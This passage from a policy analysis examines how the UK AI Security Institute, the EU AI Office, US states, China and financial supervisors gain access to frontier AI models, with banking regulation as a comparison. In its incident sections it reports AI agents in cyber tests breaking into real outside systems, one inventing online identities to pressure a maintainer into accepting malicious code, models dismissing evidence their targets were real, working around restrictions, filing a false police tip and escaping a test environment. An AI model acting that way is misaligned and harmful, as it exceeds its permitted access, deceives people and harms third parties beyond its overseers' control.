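Developers that cooperated sometimes provided much more than a finished product. In September 2025, Anthropic said it had given government researchers access to its systems at several stages of development, along with configurations it never released and internal security information (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). The researchers tried to get around early versions of its safeguards, and Anthropic changed its defences in response.

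Graham (2025), testifying for Anthropic before a committee of the US House of Representatives, said that the company's testing agreements with AISI and CAISI were voluntary and involved no payment.

AISI's access mattered most in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but kept it from the public because of its hacking ability. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement, according to NewsTimes' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes AISI as saying that the best models two years earlier "could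 barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks".

AISI could place that result on a trend because it had tested earlier models. In November 2025 it estimated that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. It revised the figure to 4.7 months in February 2026, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. At that speed, if AISI misses a model and goes a few months without a test, capabilities could come close to doubling in the meantime.

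Reliability is hard to measure from this record. AISI had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, but that total excludes any it requested and did not get, and does not show how many arrived too late for its findings to affect the release.

### Mythos 5.1

The US government had begun to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's models before September. Its export-control letter of 12 June barred foreign nationals from using them, wherever they were, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The ban applied to cyber defenders working for America's international partners, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes. Britain lobbied for an exemption, but the US government replied that there was "zero chance" (Stan, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*, 2026).

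When the US government lifted the controls on 30 June, Anthropic prepared to restore Fable 5 to users worldwide but limited Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* that it was coordinating with the government to extend access to others. Britain's AISI still tested Mythos 5 in July, so the limits on foreign customers did not prevent British testing.

Anthropic released the next version, Mythos 5.1, to approved partners on 1 September, but AISI had not received it beforehand, although comparable American organisations had, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The newspaper said this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. Google's account of Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicts that. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly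 withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026) makes the narrower claim that this was the first time AISI had been excluded from pre-release tests of an Anthropic model.

Anthropic did not explain the decision. It said in its launch announcement that only a set of American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, and that it was working with the US government to admit other domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. This suggests the government had some part in the decision, but does not show who made it.

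The timing suggested that Anthropic might have been reacting to an embarrassing report AISI had published four weeks earlier about Mythos 5's behaviour in a test. Anthropic had not linked the two events, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026). Ticong notes, however, that it had paused some outside cybersecurity evaluations after the incident. A safety pause could explain a delay, but it would not easily explain why American organisations reportedly did get access.

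British ministers avoided criticising the company. The Cabinet Office said AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised the report in the House of Commons. Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security and might also help reduce them, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

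Officials were more worried in private. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) describes fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier models. The EU was further behind. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the older Mythos 5 in September, after a delay that Tweakers' *Europese cyberwaakhond kan Mythos 5 na maanden vertraging testen* put at three months, and it still had no access to Mythos 5.1.

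### The White House request

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cybersecurity policy. In June the same office had joined in asking OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

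A senior administration official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The official said the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". Britain's AISI can still test a model before release if the American agencies finish their review in time, but the length of its testing period depends on how quickly they work.

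AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. The White House did not reply to either outlet.

It is unclear how many models the request affected. Two days before Politico's report, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) treated these three as models the companies had held back, but neither company confirmed this.

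On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the US administration had reversed its position and that developers could again give AISI early access to their models. Reuters interpreted this as a softening of the American stance towards international safety work, but got no immediate comment from the administration, OpenAI or Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

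The evidence for different parts of the story varies in strength:

| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before release | The *Financial Times*; AISI's director later acknowledged the lack of access |
| Anthropic was coordinating wider access with the US government | Anthropic, in its launch announcement |
| The White House asked both companies to wait | Two unnamed people who spoke to Politico, one of them a senior US official; an unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg |
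| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of that request | Politico said Anthropic appeared to have complied; Anthropic gave no reason |
| The White House withdrew the request | The *Telegraph*; Reuters could not immediately confirm it |

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and *Telegraph* reports. The policy itself may have changed on other dates. The gap was longer for Mythos 5.1, which was released 40 days before the *Telegraph* report. That report covered what developers were free to share and does not establish that AISI then received the model.

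Commentators disagreed about what the episode meant. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, predicted more such episodes and called it "unserious" to rely on AISI for longer than two years. McBride argued that the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, considered the episode a loss for safety as well as for Britain, because AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI.

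The episode shows that AISI's access can depend on a government to which it does not answer. AISI could neither require Anthropic to explain itself nor make the White House put its request in writing. But one withheld model and a reported request that lasted a few weeks do not show that the arrangement has collapsed. AISI and Anthropic were still working on the same problem in late October, when both published investigations of the July incident on the same day.

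Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs in a simulation, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5, but cautioned that the test did not predict real-world behaviour. The improvement may well be genuine, but losing pre-launch access also meant that an institute could not check it by running its own version of the test.

### Would a British legal power have helped?

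A British law requiring developers to give AISI access to any model 30 days before offering it in Britain would not have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was offering it only to American organisations.

The law would have covered Fable 5.1, which was released the same day for general use. Ticong explains that Fable and Mythos share one underlying model, but Mythos permits sensitive work that Fable blocks. If the law had also let AISI demand a version of Fable without safeguards, AISI could have learned much of what it wanted to know about Mythos. A narrower law covering only the product as sold would have added little except time.

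The White House reportedly made a request, which a company can lawfully refuse. A legal duty in Britain would have given Anthropic and OpenAI a reason to refuse it, and perhaps some protection if they did. A British statute would have been much weaker against a binding American order such as the June letter. Anthropic would have faced two contradictory legal duties, with its headquarters and most senior staff subject to American enforcement. Its most likely response would have been to stop offering the model in Britain.

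A bank supervisor can face a similar conflict when a foreign bank does business in its country. For example, a foreign bank might apply to take deposits in London while its own government tells it not to show the PRA certain records about its computer systems. The PRA cannot overrule that government, but it can refuse permission or limit what the bank may do, on the ground that it cannot supervise the bank effectively. A bank that wants British customers then has a reason to press its own government to relent.

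AISI had no such bargaining power in September. The power to refuse licences would give it some, but using that power would harm Britain more than it does in banking. If a foreign bank is refused a licence, its customers can use dozens of others, whereas only a few companies make models as capable as Fable. British businesses would lose access to a refused model while their competitors abroad kept it.

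The Bank of England has found that strong domestic powers do not guarantee access to an American model. In spring 2026, six weeks after Anthropic's Mythos first caused concern, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, said British banks still could not use it to check their systems for weaknesses. He said Anthropic was willing to share the model on a trial basis, but the matter was "somewhat caught up in the process with the US administration", according to iTnews' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model*. The Bank's powers over British banks did not help because the decision lay with Anthropic and the US government.

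### Incidents that testers and developers disclosed

Voluntary cooperation also includes telling others when something goes wrong. In the summer of 2026, several developers and AISI disclosed that models had taken harmful actions on the real internet during tests.

AISI's incident began with a cybersecurity exercise in which agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on and switched off some safety filters to see what the models could do. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual transfers of data out of its systems. The team contained the problem within about an hour, according to the *Incident Report* AISI published a week later.

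The exercise involved 122 runs across seven models, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026). Investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented online identities to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI knew of no real-world harm.

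Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that Mythos 5 acted outside the test's limits in nine of its 43 runs. AISI's researchers then recreated the exercise in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.

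This counts in favour of voluntary access, because AISI held the records of its own test and so could publish what had happened and investigate the cause. It also reflects badly on AISI's precautions, because the institute itself had connected the agents to the internet. That was its standard practice, which it has since ended.

The developers' own incidents were harder for outsiders to examine. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into outside systems in three cases during cybersecurity tests, and by 9 September it had disclosed a fourth. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had given the models internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found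 no attempt at concealment.

Other companies made similar admissions. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed that one of its models hacked another company during testing, and *The Indian Express* reported in September that Google had confirmed that Gemini entered three companies' systems. According to ITPro, several companies' statements referred to the same outside testing firm, Irregular. A common reporting system might have revealed such a link sooner, because one authority would have seen all the reports.

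Casar (2026), a member of Congress, wrote to Anthropic on 10 August with questions about the incidents and a request for the logs, the detailed records of what the models had done. Anthropic answered two weeks later. In a second letter, on 2 September, Casar (2026) complained that the company had not released the logs and had not fully answered most of his questions. An individual member of Congress cannot compel an answer by letter, whereas a bank examiner could have demanded the records.

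The slowest known disclosure concerned a false police tip. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller Anthropic model, submitted invented information about a murder to a Philadelphia police website for unsolved cases. The tip went to spam. Anthropic disclosed it in October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), alongside other unintended actions on real websites. In most of those cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

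The police called the roughly two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). A reporting deadline would address only part of that delay. American banks must report an incident within 36 hours of determining that it has occurred, so a similar rule would not have made Anthropic notice the tip earlier. Faster detection requires better monitoring, and an outsider can judge a company's monitoring only by seeing its records.

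Public disclosures also leave out whatever a company has missed or kept private. Casar had asked how often in the past year a model used inside Anthropic had acted outside its authorised container, the closed environment meant to confine it. Anthropic's reply did not address the question, so nobody outside the company could tell whether the published incidents were most of the total or a small share.

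## Which public bodies already have legal powers over AI developers?

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union has been able to fine a developer that withholds records or refuses access to a model. California requires developers to report certain incidents, and New York will do the same from January 2027. China's internet regulator can block a chatbot's public release until the company behind it passes a review. Some financial supervisors can inspect the cloud companies that both AI developers and banks rely on.

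Most legal powers over AI developers belong to bodies other than AI safety institutes. In South Korea, for example, the science minister holds them. The exception is the EU AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI law and also has a unit that evaluates models.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act of 2024 covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. It applies to any developer that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Developers must document their models, publish a summary of the training data and adopt a copyright policy.

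Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which are capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that these duties began on 2 August 2025, a year before the powers to enforce them. A developer must also tell the Commission once it knows a model it is working on will be among the most advanced. The developer can continue without approval, so this is closer to registration than licensing.

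OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed a voluntary code of practice that describes how developers can meet their duties. Under the code, a developer sends the AI Office a safety report on a new model around the time of its launch. It also reports a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, compared with 36 hours for American banks.

### From a question to a recall

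If a developer told the AI Office that its new model could not break into a company's network unaided, officials would probably begin by discussing the claim with the developer, because the European Commission, which includes the office, describes technical dialogue with developers as its "first tool of choice". If that did not settle the matter, they could formally request documents, such as the results of the developer's own tests. Companies must answer these requests. If one does not, the Commission can send another and then fine the company for failing to reply, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

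If the documents do not show whether the developer is complying, the AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting a board of member states. The European Commission's *Article 92*, which currently sets out this power, also allows the Office to evaluate models to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission require much more access to a model than a customer has, including access to the model's source code, its weights and the computers that host it. Evaluators can inspect and change the state of the system while they use it, and can have every level of access that the developer's employees have. The developer must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluators' work. It may also have to switch off logs of what they do, which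 makes it harder to prepare a later model for the same tests.

AISI has sometimes received similar access, but only when a developer offered it.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It must consider whether they share owners or staff with a developer, and whether they have had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. That could rule out some of the most experienced testers, since developers are the main customers for such testing.

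If the evaluation shows that the model can break into networks, *Article 93* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask the developer to take measures to reduce the risk, provided the concern is "serious and substantiated". The Commission can also ask the developer to restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it. The developer can offer its own commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding.

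Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with one of these requests up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to refusing access to a model and to supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for one with a turnover of €100 million, since 3% of its turnover is only €3 million.

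Before fining a developer, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and give the developer at least 21 days to reply in writing. The developer can see the documents behind the findings, with some protection for other companies' secrets. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission must have initial evidence of an infringement, and there must be an urgent risk of serious damage. Bank supervisors have comparable emergency powers that come directly from legislation, whereas the Commission adopted this regulation itself, under articles of the Act that authorise detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings on fines. A developer might argue in court that those articles do not authorise the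 Commission to block a product.

### Inspections

Amendments to the EU AI Act, called the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and expanded the AI Office's powers, according to CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The Act distinguishes between a model and an AI system, which is a product built on a model. The European Commission's *Article 75* now makes the AI Office the only supervisor of most systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own model.

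For these systems, the office can inspect companies remotely or on site. Its officials can enter business premises, copy data, question staff and seal rooms, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of the new *Article 75a*. If a company obstructs them, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. The office can also order a company to preserve documents. When it establishes a violation, it can make the company pay for the work, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

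The right of entry covers only premises in the EU. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, so an inspector could copy files at a Dublin office but could not demand entry to the building where most of the researchers work. The articles on models also provide for access to the model but do not mention entry to offices. A developer could therefore dispute an inspection that mainly concerned a model rather than a product built on it.

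An evaluator in Brussels can remotely examine model weights on an American server if the developer grants access, and the developer risks a fine if it refuses. But the evaluator depends on the developer to identify the right server, and might not learn of a copy the developer did not mention.

The Act also sets no timetable for inspections, so the AI Office decides whether and when to inspect a developer. American bank examiners must visit banks on a schedule, even those that have given them no cause for concern.

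### The AI Office's first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative.

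Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the questions to developers of the most advanced models covered how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. Some developers received no request because they were already in close dialogue with the Commission. The office also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules.

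After the summer's incidents, a Commission spokesman said on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October, Euronews reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

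The AI Office had decided that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report. Virkkunen said the requests concerned security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used. The August requests covered the same topics, so it is unclear whether the office had sent new ones.

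*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported on 24 November that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. By 6 December the Commission was assessing their replies and could open formal cases that month, according to a Bloomberg report covered in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). This is slow compared with the 90 days within which American supervisors must normally close a critically undercapitalised bank, but that deadline depends on a capital ratio that the law defines in advance. The AI Office has to work out what happened and whether it broke the law.

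A duty to report does not guarantee that a company will report. In May 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file the report the Act required. The reporting duty already applied in May, but the Commission could not yet impose fines.

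The office has since opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could bring it evidence that developers do not control. It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

The EU AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 people when enforcement of the AI Act began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), while AISI has more than 100 technical staff. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the office has enough legal powers but needs more resources, expertise and political backing to use them.

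### Models that are still in testing

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the summer's incidents at all. The agents escaped during tests, but the Act mainly regulates products on the market. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that applying the office's powers to unreleased models raises complex questions of interpretation.

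The Commission says a developer's duties last from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Parts of the law support this view. Developers must notify the Commission of their most advanced models while still developing them, and the power to keep a model off the market would be much less useful if it applied only after release. The exemption for testing also does not cover tests "in real world conditions", though a developer could argue that an accidental escape is not a test of that kind. Stan (2026) agrees with the Commission that it can evaluate models before release, in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

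The Commission's case is strongest when the developer intends to sell the model in the EU. It is weaker for a model such as Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which was available only to American organisations at launch, and for one that a company keeps for its own researchers. An explanatory recital at the start of the Act states that a model does not count as being on the market if its developer uses it purely for internal processes, unless it is essential to a product for others or affects people's rights. A company whose agent broke into strangers' accounts might therefore lose this exemption.

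Even if the Act applies, a recall does little about a model that nobody outside the company uses. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a developer could also say it had fixed the problem, or had shut the model down and switched to another. Pandit suggested that regulators specify the precautions they might require, such as restricting a model's internet access until the developer fixes the model's safety problems. That restriction would have addressed a direct cause of several of the summer's incidents.

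### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

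California law requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most of the kinds of incident the law lists involve death, injury or a catastrophe. If an agent hacked another company without hurting anyone, that would probably not count unless the agent had also deceived its developer in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

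SB 53 is clearer than the EU Act about models that a company uses only internally. Every three months by default, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from such use. The law defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. SB 53 does not let officials test the models or inspect the records behind the summaries. To see more, the attorney general would have to use the general powers for investigating suspected violations of state law.

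New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, a shorter deadline than California's. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

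The RAISE Act also creates an oversight office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises New York's banks and insurers. The office can receive incident reports, make rules, collect ownership statements and fees from large developers, and publish an annual report. It cannot license a developer, inspect a laboratory or stop a release, and the attorney general has to go to court to obtain a penalty.

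New York's Department of Financial Services can examine banks under banking law, but the RAISE Act does not extend that power to AI developers. The department's new office may still benefit from working beside experienced examiners, who know what a misleading report looks like. The office's power to make rules could also let it ask developers for more detail.

### China's review of public chatbots

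China has the closest equivalent to a licence. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, can in practice delay a launch until it accepts the filing. It can also order a company to explain its training data and algorithms or to suspend a service.

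A technical standard describes the tests the company must run. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The questions mainly concern content, such as political material, discrimination and privacy. A model could pass these tests and still be able to help with a cyberattack, so a strong power over releases does not by itself address the dangers that worry AISI.

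China's generative AI rules exempt companies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China, so they don't cover most internal use. The China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to the safety institutes, launched in 2025 as a network of existing research organisations and has no role in approving services.

### Companies that supply banks

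Financial supervisors also have powers over some technology companies, because an outage at one large supplier could stop many banks from working at once. In Britain, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA can then demand information from the supplier, investigate it and give it directions. They can also censure it publicly or place restrictions on the services it provides to financial firms.

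The British rules took effect in January 2025, but a year later the Treasury had not designated anyone. A House of Commons committee then urged it to designate the most important AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026.

The EU acted sooner under its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. In November 2025, the EU's three financial authorities designated 19 critical suppliers. They included Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, which all host AI models for other companies. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on the list. Google and Microsoft also develop their own models, but the authorities designated them for the technology services they provide to financial firms.

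The EU authorities can inspect a designated supplier and require information from it. If it refuses, they can charge it a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. Their advice on reducing risks is not binding, but national supervisors can ultimately tell banks to stop using a supplier that ignores their advice.

These powers are designed to protect banks. Suppose a bank uses an Anthropic model, hosted on Amazon's servers, to check payments for fraud. Supervisors can ask Amazon how quickly it could restore the service after a cyberattack. They have no comparable reason to ask whether Anthropic's next model could help someone make a pathogen, and Amazon might not know.

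### Six powers and unreleased models

Apart from China's review of public services, none of these regimes requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model, and none provides for regular examinations of developers. Besides the six powers, the table shows whether each authority can see a model before release and while its developer is using it internally.

| | EU AI Office | California and New York | China's internet regulator | British and EU regimes for suppliers to finance |
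|---|---|---|---|---|
| To license | No; developers notify the Commission of advanced models | No | In effect, for public services | No; the authorities designate suppliers |
| To demand information | Yes | Set reports; more requires an investigation | Yes | Yes, from designated suppliers |
| To enter and examine | Yes, at EU premises for certain AI systems; it can also require access to models | No | Yes; companies must cooperate | Yes, for designated suppliers |
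| To give orders | Yes, up to withdrawal or recall | Not without a court | Yes; it can suspend a service | Britain: yes. EU: recommendations, backed by national supervisors' powers over banks |
| To punish | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Penalties through the courts | Yes | Britain: censure and restrictions. EU: daily payments |
| To share findings abroad | With foreign regulators, under confidentiality agreements | No express power | The 2023 rules do not provide for it | Yes, by agreement with foreign authorities |
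| Before release? | The Commission says yes; lawyers disagree | No; officials read the developer's reports | It can review services intended for the Chinese public | Not designed for this |
| During internal use? | Disputed | Only the developer's summaries of its risk assessments | Generally no | Not designed for this |

The AI Office's power to share findings may not help the safety institutes much. Article 78 of the Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities" in other countries that have agreed to protect it, but AISI is not a regulator. If the AI Office used its powers to obtain a developer's internal test results, it probably could not pass them to AISI under this provision without the developer's consent.

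## Why do networks of financial regulators depend on their members' legal powers?

International groups such as the Basel Committee and IOSCO organise cooperation between financial supervisors and agree on common standards, but they cannot license a bank, demand a document or fine anyone. Their decisions take effect only when members use their legal powers at home.

### How the networks work

*Transgovernmental Relations and International Organizations* (Keohane and Nye, 1974) defines "transgovernmental relations" as direct dealings between parts of different governments that cabinets and chief executives do not closely guide. For example, a Federal Reserve examiner might telephone a counterpart at the Bank of England about a bank with offices in both countries, without going through either foreign ministry. A transgovernmental network is a lasting group of agencies that deal with one another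 in this way.

In *A New World Order* (2004), the legal scholar Anne-Marie Slaughter describes three main kinds of network. Some mainly exchange information, some help their members enforce the law, and others bring national rules closer together. In practice these activities overlap.

Slaughter explains the networks' influence using Nye's distinction between hard and soft power. Hard power changes behaviour through rewards and threats, while soft power relies on persuasion and example. Members of a network have only soft power over one another. But once officials agree on a course of action, they have "as much hard power as they possess within their own domestic political systems".

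A member's implementation power is its legal ability to put the network's agreements into effect in its own country. Suppose a network agrees that banks should hold more capital against property loans. A supervisor that can write capital rules could issue a new one within months. If the country's capital rules are in a statute, the supervisor has to persuade the legislature to amend it. A member with only advisory powers can publish a recommendation, which banks may ignore.

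Supervisors rely on networks partly because of decisions that governments made in the 1940s. Verdier (2013), in *The Political Economy of International Financial Regulation*, explains that the planners of the post-war economy wanted treaties and formal organisations for currencies and trade. They expected governments to strictly limit private capital flows between countries, so they saw no need for a body to regulate international finance. When the fixed exchange rate system collapsed in the 1970s, regulators faced new cross-border problems but had no authority to make binding agreements, so they created informal groups and non-binding standards.

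A network can also help a weak regulator gain powers. Kal Raustiala, whose work Slaughter draws on, studied networks of securities, antitrust and environmental regulators and found that they spread rules from stronger states to weaker ones and helped the weaker states build the capacity to apply them. The SEC, for instance, trained hundreds of foreign regulators each year. If a foreign authority lacked the power to carry out a cooperation agreement, the SEC generally asked it to seek legislation. The SEC had a practical reason to ask, since a partner that cannot obtain a suspect's bank records is little help in a fraud investigation.

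### BCCI and the 1992 standards

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) had offices in about 70 countries. It registered its holding company and one of its two main banks in Luxembourg, and the other main bank in the Cayman Islands. Its managers ran much of the business from London. Luxembourg's supervisor was nominally responsible for the group, which did nearly all its business in other countries. For years the two main banks had different auditors, which made it easier to hide losses by moving transactions between the banks.

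In the late 1980s none of BCCI's supervisors could examine the whole group, so several of them began meeting to compare what they knew. In 1991 an auditors' report described fraud on a huge scale, and on 5 July regulators in several countries closed the bank's offices. Verdier cites BCCI as a dramatic example of how a global firm can escape effective regulation when national authorities do not clearly divide responsibility for it.

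The Basel Committee already had an agreement on dividing this responsibility, the Concordat of 1975, which it had revised in 1983. In July 1992 it turned some of the Concordat's principles into four minimum standards:

1. A home supervisor should capably oversee an international bank's business worldwide.
2. Both the home and the host supervisor should consent before a bank opens an office abroad.
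3. The home supervisor should have the right to gather information from the bank's foreign offices.
4. If a host supervisor finds that a bank or its home supervisor does not meet one of the first three standards, it can restrict the bank, and can refuse to let it open an office.

The fourth standard made the others matter to banks, but it depended on the host country's law. Suppose a bank wants to open a branch in New York, but its home country's law prevents its supervisor from seeing the records of its foreign subsidiaries. The Basel Committee has no power to reject the application. Congress gave the Federal Reserve that power in the Foreign Bank Supervision Enhancement Act of December 1991, part of the same legislation that introduced prompt corrective action. The Act requires foreign banks to get the Federal Reserve's approval before opening a branch. To be approved, a bank must generally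 be supervised comprehensively, as a whole, by its home country, and the Federal Reserve can close existing branches if that supervision is missing.

This power, like the PRA's power to turn away a foreign bank, gives the bank a reason to press its own government for change. The European Union also changed its law, with a 1995 directive that required banks to keep their head office in the same member state as their registered office. That rule would have prevented BCCI from registering in Luxembourg while running its business from London.

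A host supervisor's refusal has less effect if few foreign banks want to enter its market. The supervisor also has to be willing to turn a bank away, which may be difficult in a country that needs foreign investment. The 1992 standards left each host to decide whether to refuse a bank, so they could not ensure that all hosts would be equally strict.

### The securities regulators' entrance test

The *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding* (2002) is IOSCO's main agreement on cooperation. It is not legally binding, but a securities regulator can sign it only if it shows that its country's law allows it to do what the memorandum describes.

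A signatory must be able to get records detailed enough to reconstruct a trade in securities, including the movement of money through bank accounts. It must be able to find out who owns or controls the company behind an account, and to take statements from people who may have relevant information. Another government body may hold some of these powers, provided the regulator can get the results. The law must also let the regulator give the material to foreign counterparts, and bank secrecy must not prevent this.

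Suppose an SEC investigator notices that someone used an account at a Lisbon broker to buy shares in an American company the day before a takeover bid. The SEC cannot easily compel the Portuguese broker to hand over the account records, so it sends a written request to Portugal's securities regulator. That regulator uses Portuguese law to obtain the records, then identifies the person who controls the company that owns the account. It sends the records to the SEC, which can use them in a case against that person. The Portuguese regulator cannot refuse merely because the trade would have been legal in Portugal.

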